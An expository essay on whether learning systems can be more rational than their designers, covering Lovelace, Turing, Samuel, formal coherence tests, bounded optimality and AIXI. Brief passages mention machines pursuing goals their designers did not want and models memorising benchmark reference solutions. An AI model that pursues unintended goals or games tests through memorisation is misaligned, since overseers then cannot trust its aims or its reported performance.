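# Whether Machines Can Be More Rational Than the People Who Design Them

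## The question, and the choices people make when they build a learning system

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. People choose a structure, and a training procedure works within it, adjusting the numbers until the program fits a body of data or earns a high reward. Such programs price houses, play board games, recognise faces and write software.

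People write a learning system's training procedure, pick its data and decide what counts as doing well. Some conclude from this that the system cannot be more rational than people are, since it seems that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in. By "rational" they mean, roughly, that an agent believes what its evidence supports and does what serves its goals (stricter definitions exist, and they do not all agree). The conclusion combines three claims that can be true or false independently: that human choices limit how well a machine performs, how coherent its beliefs and choices are, and which goals it has.

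### Lovelace's objection

The idea is older than electronic computers. In the 1840s Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. Lovelace wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The same notes recommend the engine for work that people do badly, though this remark is often read as being about how good a machine can be. Lovelace's example was a table of about 295 coefficients describing the moon's motion. The calculations of three astronomers agreed exactly on only 101 of them, and Lovelace expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation, which would make it more accurate than the people giving it orders.

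The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) named "Lady Lovelace's Objection" and replied to it. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurried and slipshod way. People do not see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, but the objection is tempting if one assumes they do. For example, a person can write down the rules of chess and a method for searching through moves without knowing which move the method will pick.

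Turing's other reply concerned machines that learn. Instead of programming an adult mind, he proposed programming something like a child's and then teaching it, partly by rewards and punishments. He noted an apparent paradox, which is that a machine whose behavior is always described by fixed rules can still change its rules. He explained that learning changes only a set of less important, temporary rules and leaves the fixed ones alone, and he suggested the United States Constitution as a parallel. The teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Turing did not expect the machine to be perfect, since learnt processes never give completely certain results. But given all this, he thought it strange to keep saying that a machine does only what we know how to order it to do.

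Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of machine play. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) took this as evidence that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and warned that this could make them dangerous. Samuel disagreed, writing in *Science* that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", and that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer (quoted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*). This is consistent with his checkers result, since he accepted that the machine had more skill than its author but denied that it had purposes of its own.

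The current form of the objection is about data. *A Review of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and its Applications* (2023) says that AI systems are "only as smart as the data used to train them". A more careful version holds that a model only recombines patterns it has observed, so those patterns limit what it can do, however large it grows. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) tested this with a transformer, the network design behind most current language software. The transformer succeeded on a task where recombining seen patterns provably could not work. The result shows that the design can compute rules absent from its data, but the paper leaves open how often any particular commercial model does so.

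A model trained only on human records may also come to understand more than the people who wrote them. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who spent years recording the positions of Mars but never found the law that governs them. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it worked out planetary motion than if it only matched Brahe's understanding, so training would favour working it out. The example is fanciful, but the general point seems right. People write about a world they only partly understand, and predicting their writing well can take more understanding than producing it did.

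### Four choices in a small example

Suppose an estate agent wants a program that predicts what a house will sell for. Before training starts, the agent has to choose the architecture, the training code, the data and the objective. *Dive into Deep Learning Chapter 1* (2024), a reader's notes on a textbook, gives much the same list: the data, a model, an objective function and an algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers.

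The architecture is the fixed structure of the model, which determines what functions it can represent and which it learns easily. A very simple architecture multiplies the floor area *x* by a single adjustable number *w* to predict a price of *wx*. It can represent only straight lines through zero. If an extra square metre adds less to the price of a mansion than to the price of a cottage, this model cannot represent the difference, whatever data the agent collects.

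A neural network avoids most of this restriction by combining many such weighted sums with nonlinear steps between them. Mathematicians proved decades ago that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as one likes. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that general machine intelligence is impossible, but they grant that the capacity to represent functions is not the obstacle. They object that the theorem does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right weights, and that it assumes there is a stable function to find.

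The objective is the quantity that training increases or decreases. The agent might choose the average squared error over *n* past sales,

L(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*wxᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *yᵢ* is the price that house *i* fetched. This looks like a technicality and isn't. Say three identical houses sold for 200,000, 210,000 and 490,000. The prediction that minimises squared error is 300,000, the mean. Had the agent chosen the absolute size of the error instead, the best prediction would be 210,000, the median. Both are sensible predictions, and a seller hoping for a typical price would want the median. If what the agent really wants is satisfied clients, then either measure of error is a proxy, a measurable quantity standing in for what people want.

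The training code does the adjusting. A common method nudges *w* in whichever direction reduces the error:

new *w* = *w* − *η* · 2(*wx* − *y*)*x*,

where *η* is a step size that the programmer picks. Take one house of 100 square metres that sold for 300 thousand, and start with *w* = 2, which predicts 200. With *η* = 0.00001 the first step moves *w* to 2.2 and the prediction to 220. The next gives 236, and the number creeps towards 3. Nobody typed in the 3. The programmer's choice still matters, though: with a step eleven times as large, each correction would overshoot by more than the one before, and *w* would never settle.

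The remaining choice is the data. A model can learn whatever regularities the records of past sales contain, but those records give no information about houses that never sold. Landgrebe and Smith stress that a small average error on past examples is little evidence of accuracy on future cases unless those cases come from the same distribution, and a new railway line or a banking crisis can change that distribution.

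More records of the same kind do not always help. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give the example of a May 2024 poll in which 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people approached had responded. Without any assumptions about the people who did not answer, true support could lie anywhere between 0.7% and 99.4%. Only a different type of data, or a credible assumption about those people, can narrow that range. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning will beat people at finding such assumptions. They may be right, but the range is just as wide for a human analyst, and they say that human researchers have reached no consensus on how to proceed. The limits of the poll therefore give no reason to think people will stay ahead of machines.

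### Learning from examples and learning from reward

The same four choices can produce very different kinds of training. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce the behaviour recorded in examples. A chess program trained this way learns from masters' games to predict the move the master made. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure rewards the results of the model's own attempts. A chess program plays games, and the procedure strengthens whatever led to wins, even if no master has played those moves before.

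A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first train it to predict mostly human writing, which is imitation learning on a huge scale. The result is a base model, which has had no training on reward. Developers then commonly add reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to math problems.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes text prediction as approaching a fixed target, the distribution of human text, with larger models mastering increasingly rare abilities needed to predict it. Training on rewards or machine-generated data changes that target. Someone who argues that models cannot surpass their human examples is therefore talking about base models, and needs a further argument to cover later training.

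Turing pointed out, however, that if a teacher could communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number given. People usually supply much more than that. Samuel gave his program the rules of checkers, a procedure for looking several moves ahead, a bias toward finishing off won games, and a list of features that might matter in a position. He called the list redundant and incomplete, and he did not tell the program how much each feature should count. He also resisted the temptation to improve its play with standard openings.

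Samuel fixed one thing in the program, that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He wrote that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

### Whose limit is it?

The designer's choices limit the system, but it doesn't follow that the designer's abilities do. Suppose the estate agent knows that large houses sell for less per square metre, but picks the straight-line model because it is simple. The model now has a limit that the agent lacks. Or suppose the agent's own valuations are off by 20% on average. The architecture, the training code and the objective don't refer to those valuations, so if the data are actual sale prices, the agent's error can't affect the model.

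The agent's weakness can reach the model if the agent trains it on valuations instead of sales. A designer's weakness can reach a system only through one of the four choices, and one can check case by case whether it does. The most obvious route is human judgement used as data. Another is an objective that depends on people recognising good work, because a mistake that fools the judges then earns the same reward as a correct answer.

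A designer can have full control over a machine and still be worse than it at its task. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) describes a hypothetical chess machine that beats the designer of its program, who then weakens its play out of annoyance.

### What would count against each claim

The performance claim is that human choices keep a machine's results at or below the human level. The crude version is that a machine cannot outperform its own designers, which Samuel's checkers program refuted in 1959. The more interesting version is that a machine cannot outperform the best people. A machine that scores higher than they do is evidence against this version if the scoring does not depend on human opinion, as in a game with clear rules or a forecast that can be checked against later events.

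Coherence means consistency among an agent's own beliefs and choices, so that no set of bets or trades is certain to cost it money. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 70% and the chance of no rain at 50% is incoherent, and a bookmaker could profit from them whatever the weather. The coherence claim is that systems built by inconsistent people will be at least as inconsistent. A system that contradicts itself less often than people do on the same questions would be evidence against this claim. High performance alone won't settle the question, because a program might play superb chess and have no beliefs about rain. A perfectly coherent agent can also be badly wrong about the world.

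Samuel defended the goals claim, which holds that whatever a machine aims at, people put there. A system that reliably pursued something its designers neither specified nor wanted would count against it. Wiener worried about a similar case, in which the machine faithfully pursues the purpose put into it, but that purpose turns out to be only a "colorful imitation" of what people desired. Unlike the other two claims, the goals claim places no limit on a machine's rationality even if it is entirely true, because a machine could take its aim wholly from people and pursue it far better than they can. A machine that acquired an aim of its own would not be more rational for that reason.

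### Where researchers stand

*Rationality in current era* (Das, 2022) sorts about five years of research into three schools. All three start from bounded rationality, the idea that real agents decide with limited information, time and computing power. Sceptics hold that human intelligence will stay ahead of machines and these bounds will remain. A second group expects advances in computing mainly to improve our understanding of the bounds. Optimists expect AI to push them outward, towards perfect rationality. Marwala (2018), whom Das places among the optimists, concludes in *The limit of artificial intelligence* that machines can never be fully rational but can be more rational than humans.

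Das found that most of the works expected higher rationality, but that count is weak evidence. The survey predates the current generation of systems, and many of its entries concern people who use machines as aids rather than how rational a machine is by itself. Some of the scepticism is also about other questions. One sceptical work argues that AI cannot replace people in jobs full of relationships and social context, and a person could agree with that and still think that machines make better forecasts.

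Arguments in principle can establish whether the way people build these systems imposes a ceiling, but not where any actual system stands. Controlled experiments get closer, because a researcher who knows exactly how good the training examples were can measure whether the trained model is better, and then see what changes when reward replaces examples. Researchers can test coherence by giving language models the tests psychologists use to study human judgement. Cases where a system satisfied its stated objective but dismayed its designers are evidence about goals. Contests against the best people are evidence about performance, as is the work of AI systems that design AI methods and so make some of the four choices themselves.

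Test scores can make a model look better or worse than it is. Landgrebe and Smith point to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that developers used for years to advertise their models. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions and so made models look worse. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which made them look better.

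## Definitions of rationality that can be applied to a machine

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have written several definitions of rationality that are precise enough to apply to a program. Some concern whether an agent's beliefs and choices are consistent, and others concern how well it does with the information and computing power it has. To apply any of them, someone must first supply the events, the probabilities, the computer or the goal, and a designer's mistakes could enter that way.

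### Coherent beliefs

Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a ticket that is worth 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 for a ticket that is worth 1 if it does not. Each price is reasonable on its own, but a bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets takes in 1.10 and pays out 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published a theorem that covers every case of this kind. Suppose an agent names a price p(E) between 0 and 1 for a ticket on each event E in a finite list, and will either buy or sell at that price. Then a Dutch book against the agent exists unless its prices fit a probability measure. A probability measure assigns 1 to an event that is certain to happen, and when two events cannot both happen, it assigns "one or the other" the sum of their separate numbers. Conversely, if the prices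 fit a probability measure, every bet has an average payoff of zero when calculated with the agent's own prices as probabilities, so no sum of such bets can be negative in every case.

The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses the theorem to measure how incoherent an agent is. A bettor chooses a stake *bᵢ* on each event, positive to buy tickets and negative to sell them. The bettor's profit if the world turns out to be in state ω is

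Π(ω) = Σ *bᵢ* (1ᵢ(ω) − p(*Eᵢ*)),

where 1ᵢ(ω) is 1 if event *Eᵢ* happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit that the bettor can guarantee in every state when the sizes of the stakes add up to at most 1. Against the agent above, the best plan is to sell it half of each ticket, which brings in 0.55 and costs 0.50. The measure is therefore 0.05, and for a coherent agent it would be 0.

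The tester has to choose the events and know how they are logically related, for instance that "rain in Boston but not in New York" is a case of "rain in Boston", but doesn't need to know whether it rained. This makes the test easy to run, but an agent that gives a 99% chance of rain in the Sahara tomorrow passes as long as it gives 1% to no rain. Checking whether events to which an agent gives 70% happen 70% of the time requires a record of outcomes, and an agent can do well on that check even if its probabilities contradict each other.

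I think betting arguments apply even to a program that never offers to bet on the probabilities it states, because the bets only expose a contradiction that would be there without them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test without bets, which checks whether p(A) + p(B) − p(A and B) − p(A or B) equals zero for any two events A and B. The paper also cautions that a model may fail such a test because of the question's wording, even though it has the underlying ability.

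No real agent can be fully coherent. The probability axioms, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, require an agent to give probability 1 to every truth of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"). Some of those truths are thousands of symbols long, and an agent with limited time may not recognise them. We can therefore only compare how close machines and people come to full coherence.

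### Coherent choices

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a mathematician and an economist, gave the best-known conditions for consistent choice in the 1940s. Their agent chooses among gambles, each of which yields various outcomes with given probabilities. The researcher Abram Demski lists the four axioms, which in plain words are:

- Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
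- Transitivity. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity. If the agent ranks B between A and C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.

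An agent satisfies all four if and only if one can assign each outcome x a number u(x), its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, Σ *pᵢ* u(*xᵢ*). The numbers come from the agent's own choices. If it is indifferent between a sure 40 dollars and a coin flip for 100 dollars or nothing, and we set u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, then u(40) must be 0.5. The agent must then prefer the sure 40 dollars to a 45% chance of 100 dollars, or it violates an axiom.

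The usual argument for transitivity, which economists call the money pump, resembles the Dutch book. An agent that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps it has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies.

Completeness is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers do not think rationality requires it, since an agent may have no view about some pairs of options. Most decision theorists require only that the agent could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other rules. Unknown odds raise a similar dispute. Many people would rather bet on a coin they know to be fair than on a coin of unknown bias, whichever side they have to bet on. The standard theory of expected utility under uncertainty forbids this pattern, but Andrews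 notes that some people might want it in a system that faces real uncertainty, and that weaker sets of axioms permit it. One such set describes an agent that considers several probability distributions and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for that option. Mathematics doesn't settle which axioms a machine should satisfy, so someone has to choose them.

The probabilities also come from outside in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that they can be interpreted as objective chances, like those of a fair die, whereas later theorists such as Leonard Savage used the agent's own degrees of belief. The description of the outcomes comes from outside as well. A polite guest may take the small slice of cake when the only other slice is medium, but the medium slice when there is also a large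 one. These choices are inconsistent if the outcomes are just slices of cake, but consistent if "taking the biggest slice" counts as a separate outcome.

Testing the axioms in full would require knowing an agent's preference between every pair of gambles, but only a finite record of choices is ever available. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test such a record, using purchases at known prices. If an agent bought bundle A when it could have afforded bundle B, then A is revealed preferred to B, meaning that the agent likes A at least as much as B. Afriat's theorem uses the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, which rules out certain cycles in these preferences: if A is revealed preferred to B, directly or through a chain of other purchases, then when the agent bought B, A must not have cost less than B. The theorem states that a record satisfies this axiom if and only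 if some well-behaved utility function (continuous, concave and never lower for having more) accounts for every purchase in it.

Suppose an agent has an income of 10 on each of two shopping trips. On the first trip, the two goods cost 1 and 2, and it buys 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second. On the second trip, the prices are 2 and 1, and it buys 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second.

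| Prices | Cost of bundle (2, 4) | Cost of bundle (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 10, bought | 8 |
| (2, 1) | 8 | 10, bought |

On each trip the agent could have bought the other bundle for 2 less. Its first purchase reveals that it likes (2, 4) at least as much as (4, 2). But on the second trip it paid 10 for (4, 2) when (2, 4) cost 8, which breaks the axiom. The agent buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and by swapping the two purchases it would have ended up with the same goods for 16 instead of 20.

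Afriat's theorem also supplies a set of inequalities that a computer can check. The record passes if there are numbers *u₁* and *u₂* for the utility of the two bundles, and positive numbers *λ₁* and *λ₂* for the value of an extra unit of money on each trip, such that

*u₂* − *u₁* ≤ *λ₁*(8 − 10) and *u₁* − *u₂* ≤ *λ₂*(8 − 10).

Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(*λ₁* + *λ₂*), which is impossible, so no utility function of this kind can explain what the agent did.

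The Critical Cost Efficiency Index measures how bad the violation is. For a factor *e* between 0 and 1, a rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost at most *e* times what the agent spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear, so a fully consistent record scores 1. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction lasts until *e* falls to 0.8, and the index is 0.8. The usual interpretation is that this agent wasted as much as a fifth of its budget, though the economist Federico Echenique has questioned how people interpret the index.

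The index also has a technical flaw. If a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one, the index can be 1 even though the record breaks the axiom. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous range removes the problem for an agent that spends its whole budget, because exact ties then have probability zero. Alternative indices based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent avoid the flaw, but they can jump when the agent's purchases change only slightly.

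An agent with consistent beliefs and consistent tastes could still fail to combine them when it decides under uncertainty. In 2015 Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition that tests for this. Their agent spends a budget on tickets that each pay out in one state of the world, such as a wet summer or a dry one. The purchases satisfy the condition exactly when one set of probabilities and one utility function for money can explain them all, without the agent ever seeking risk for its own sake. Andrews found no sign that anyone had run this test on a language model.

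### Checking coherence without human judges

The theorems of de Finetti, Afriat, and Echenique and Saito all give "if and only if" conditions for rationality, and Andrews argues that this makes them useful for AI. A researcher can invent thousands of choice problems, give them to a model and calculate its inconsistency from its answers alone, without grading them or waiting for events to happen. Because the conditions are exact, if a model's answers satisfy them, no other test of the same answers could show a violation of this notion of rationality. Andrews suggests using these inconsistency scores to train models as well as to evaluate them.

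This helps in testing the claim that inconsistent people can only build inconsistent machines. The researchers who write the questions may be as inconsistent as anyone, but their own opinions about rain or groceries don't enter the calculation. They must still decide what counts as one agent. A language model can answer as a cautious pensioner or as a gambler, and there is no obvious reason why the two should agree, so Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions. But if the model changes its answer when someone merely rewords a question, Andrews counts that as a violation.

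Coherence does not determine goals, however. A shopper who spends the whole budget on matches every week passes Afriat's test perfectly. Andrews states that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have terrible probabilities and a terrible utility function. Training on coherence alone might encourage a model to adopt a simple, useless rule like the shopper's, since such rules are easy to follow consistently. Andrews therefore proposes these scores as a supplement to other kinds of evaluation and training.

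### Agents with limited time and computing power

The definitions so far assume that thinking takes no time or effort. The literature on bounded rationality drops that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces this literature to work that the economist Herbert Simon published in 1955. Simon's best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, examines options as they come, and stops at the first one that meets it. Someone selling a house might decide to take the first offer of at least 300,000. The seller then doesn't have to predict every later offer, but still needs a way to choose the minimum, and a bad choice leads to a cheap sale or an endless wait.

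In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian thought that satisficing described many real agents well but gave no general guide to designing one. They wanted a standard that a real machine could meet. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, and no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because calculation takes time. A program that only has to reach the right answer eventually might take 10⁵⁰ times too long in chess. Having the agent work out which calculations are worth doing doesn't help much either, because that problem can be harder than the original one.

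Their solution was to judge programs instead of single actions. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it faces:

*l*\* = argmax V(*l*, M, **E**), over all programs *l* that machine M can run.

Here **E** is a set of environments with a probability for each, and V is the average utility of the outcomes when program *l* runs on machine M in those environments. Russell and Subramanian give the example of chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of memory. Eight megabytes is 2²⁶ bits, so the memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs. Because this number is finite, at least one of those programs must have the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

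In simpler cases one can find the best program. Russell and Subramanian consider a machine that reads addresses on envelopes and must send each envelope to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three procedures for reading an address. The first takes 2 seconds and produces decisions worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and averages 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and averages 0.7. If the next envelope always arrives 6 seconds later, they prove that the best program runs only the 5-second procedure. The 7-second procedure makes better decisions but would jam the machine, though it would be the right choice if envelopes arrived 8 seconds apart.

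Bounded optimality is defined relative to a machine, a distribution of environments and a utility function, all specified from outside the program. Russell and Subramanian describe the utility function as external to the agent because it defines the designer's problem and need not appear anywhere in the program. A program is compared only with others that could run on the same machine, so the best possible program for a thermostat chip is bounded-optimal, while a chess program that beats every human but wastes half its computing power is not. Anyone who calls a machine more rational than a person therefore has to say whether they mean that it gets better results, as most seem to, or that it makes better use of its resources.

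Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) describe rationality as a fit between the structure of a mind and the structure of its environment, which they call ecological rationality. On their view, a simple rule of thumb need not be a defective version of an ideal calculation. In one of their examples, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities guesses that it is the larger one. This takes almost no effort and works if large cities get talked about more. Where fame is unrelated to size, the rule is useless, so whether it is rational depends on where the agent uses it. Much the same is true of a learning system whose training data came from one kind of environment.

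### Success across every computable environment

One might try to avoid choosing an environment by including all of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They were defining intelligence, not rationality, but the two notions are close because their ideal agent maximises expected success. Unlike Russell and Subramanian, they make no allowance for an agent's hardware. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

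Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in a set E.

The agent π is a rule that chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the player guesses the number of heads and wins a dollar for being right. With fair coins, the best plan is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who keeps count of the results will switch to a different guess. The goal is part of the environment because the environment supplies the rewards. The set E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment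 μ.

The remaining term sets each environment's weight. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1024 as much.

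Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, but its next value is 58. Both answers fit the data, but hardly anyone would call 58 as good an answer as 10.

The formula rewards choices that are reasonable given the evidence, even when they sometimes turn out badly. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks a player "Yes or No?" about each one in turn. After twelve rounds, the player has clear evidence that "Yes" wins the note. The player doesn't know that the man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, though a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive by luck. Such luck should have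 little effect when performance is averaged over all environments.

By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter could not say how people would score. They thought people would do well in very simple environments, but human brains are specialised for information from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score almost as well.

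The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined some years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every program that might be producing what it observes. It discards the programs that contradict its history and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It then works out which course of action has the highest expected total reward under those weights, takes the first action, and repeats the process after its next observation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI rational in the sense that it tries to maximise its long-term reward.

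No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program that prints a given string requires knowing whether each shorter program will ever print it. Some programs run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. Even without this problem, working through every possible future would take far too much computation. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, notes that some algorithms approach AIXI as they get more computing power, though the brute-force versions need enormous increases for modest gains. It also acknowledges that AIXI lies outside the class of environments it considers, so it cannot model itself as part of the world. A 2025 extension of the theory addresses this.

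The more damaging objection concerns the word "shortest", because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. In the theory's terms, it depends on the reference machine, the universal computer on which all the programs run. This hardly matters for prediction. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

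Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how large the effect can be. For any behaviour a computer could follow, however foolish, they construct a reference machine on which AIXI begins with a strong belief that the world will behave normally while it acts that way, but will give it zero reward forever if it ever does anything else. AIXI then sticks to that behaviour as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from it. It never learns that the belief is false, because it would have to act differently to find out. When predicting a string of bits, for example, AIXI could get only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing at random.

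AIXI's score can therefore be arbitrarily close to the minimum if the machine used to build it differs from the machine used to score it. With some choices of scoring machine, a program that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is subjective. I find this conclusion hard to reject, given that Hutter invented AIXI and helped invent the measure.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the reference machines in these proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. An obvious rule is to allow only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some standard machine with a short translation program. Which machines qualify then depends on the choice of standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also observes. Some bad machines need only a short translation program. By Leike and Hutter's figures, about ten extra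 bits are enough to run the normal machine on a rigged one that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. An attempt to define a natural machine by averaging over all machines failed because no stable average exists.

Dominitz and Manski do not accept Occam's razor as a motivation for the definition. If they are right, even a perfectly natural reference machine would not make the measure authoritative, since someone would still have to explain why success in simple worlds should count for more than success in complex ones.

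The measure is still of some use. Any reference machine a programmer would pick is very unlikely to rank a program that does nothing above one that learns quickly. But the ranking of two capable agents with different strengths could easily depend on the reference machine, and a comparison between people and a good machine is likely to be of that kind. The measure includes every environment, but the choice of reference machine is still a human judgement about which environments matter.

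### Whether goals can be irrational

These definitions all take the agent's goals as given, or leave them to whoever sets the rewards. The philosopher David Hume defended the general idea in the eighteenth century. He held that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but not to determine what to want, and that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

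Other philosophers think that rationality also covers the choice of ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will come on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. He knows what agony is like, and his preferences can satisfy every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Parfit thought him irrational anyway, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. I suspect most people would agree.

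If Parfit is right, a machine could be perfectly coherent, use its hardware as well as possible, and still be irrational because what it pursues is worthless. The goals people give a machine would then affect how rational it is, whereas on Hume's view they don't. A designer with bad aims could pass on a defect in rationality, and a machine would become more rational by recognising a bad aim and giving it up.

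Parfit's view is hard to apply because there is no agreed way to test whether an end is worth having, though there are agreed ways to test whether an agent's probabilities are consistent or whether its purchases reveal circular preferences. A person who judged a machine's goals would mostly be comparing them with their own. That doesn't show that Parfit was wrong, since people can be right about ends without having a test for them. But experiments can only measure rationality in the narrower sense of how well an agent's beliefs and actions serve fixed goals.

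## Arguments in principle about whether designers' limits pass to machines

People have partial information, faulty methods and limited brains, both when they reason and when they build learning systems. Several arguments conclude from facts like these, without examining any particular machine, that machines cannot reason better than people. These arguments must assume that the designers' limits pass to the machine. The most general version of this assumption is that nothing can reason better than whatever produced it. Humans are a counterexample, because natural selection produced their brains and does not reason at all. One could object that selection had billions of years of trial and error, but training a machine also works by trial and error.

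### Incomplete data, wrong models and unproved optima

Marwala asks whether people, who do not maximise utility, can create machines that do. He answers no, for three reasons:

1. A fully rational decision uses all the relevant information, but a machine's data are always incomplete and imperfect.
2. It relies on a correct model of the world, but every model is wrong, as the statistician George Box observed.
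3. It is the best decision available, but in most practical problems nobody can know that a solution is the best one.

Marwala's third premise is that we can never know whether we have found the best solution to a non-convex problem. A convex problem is like a valley with a single bottom, where anyone who keeps walking downhill reaches the lowest point. A non-convex problem can have many valleys, and a walker who reaches the bottom of one may have missed a deeper one. The premise is too strong as a general claim, because we can sometimes prove that a solution is the best. For example, the function x⁴ − 2x² has two valleys, but it equals (x² − 1)² − 1. A square is never negative, so the function never falls below −1, the value it takes at x = 1 and x = −1. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large neural network, however, so the premise holds for the systems that matter here.

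Marwala also overstates the second premise when he writes that "a wrong premise cannot result in a rational outcome". By that standard, an engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's mechanics is irrational, since we know from relativity that Newton's mechanics is slightly wrong. He then makes the more plausible claim that the more wrong the model is, the less rational the decision.

If "fully rational" means making the perfect decision every time, Marwala's conclusion is correct. But none of his premises is about the designer, and all of them apply to people too. For example, no person can take in the table of 10,000 variables he describes. The argument therefore implies that both people and machines fall short of perfect rationality, but it doesn't establish which comes closer.

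Marwala thinks machines can come closer to full rationality than people can, because technology keeps extending their limits until it reaches some physical barrier. He calls this flexibly bounded rationality. His evidence is mostly the growth of computing power. That is not enough by itself, since a faster computer with a bad model reaches the same bad decision sooner. But the growth does show that machines are not limited to the level of a human brain, and Marwala claims only that they can be more rational than people, not that they always are.

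### Ties, weights and matters of taste

A different worry is that a machine's rationality might just reflect the taste of whoever built it. In *Relative rationality*, Marwala (2019) concludes that machine rationality is subjective, though some of his reasons are much stronger than others.

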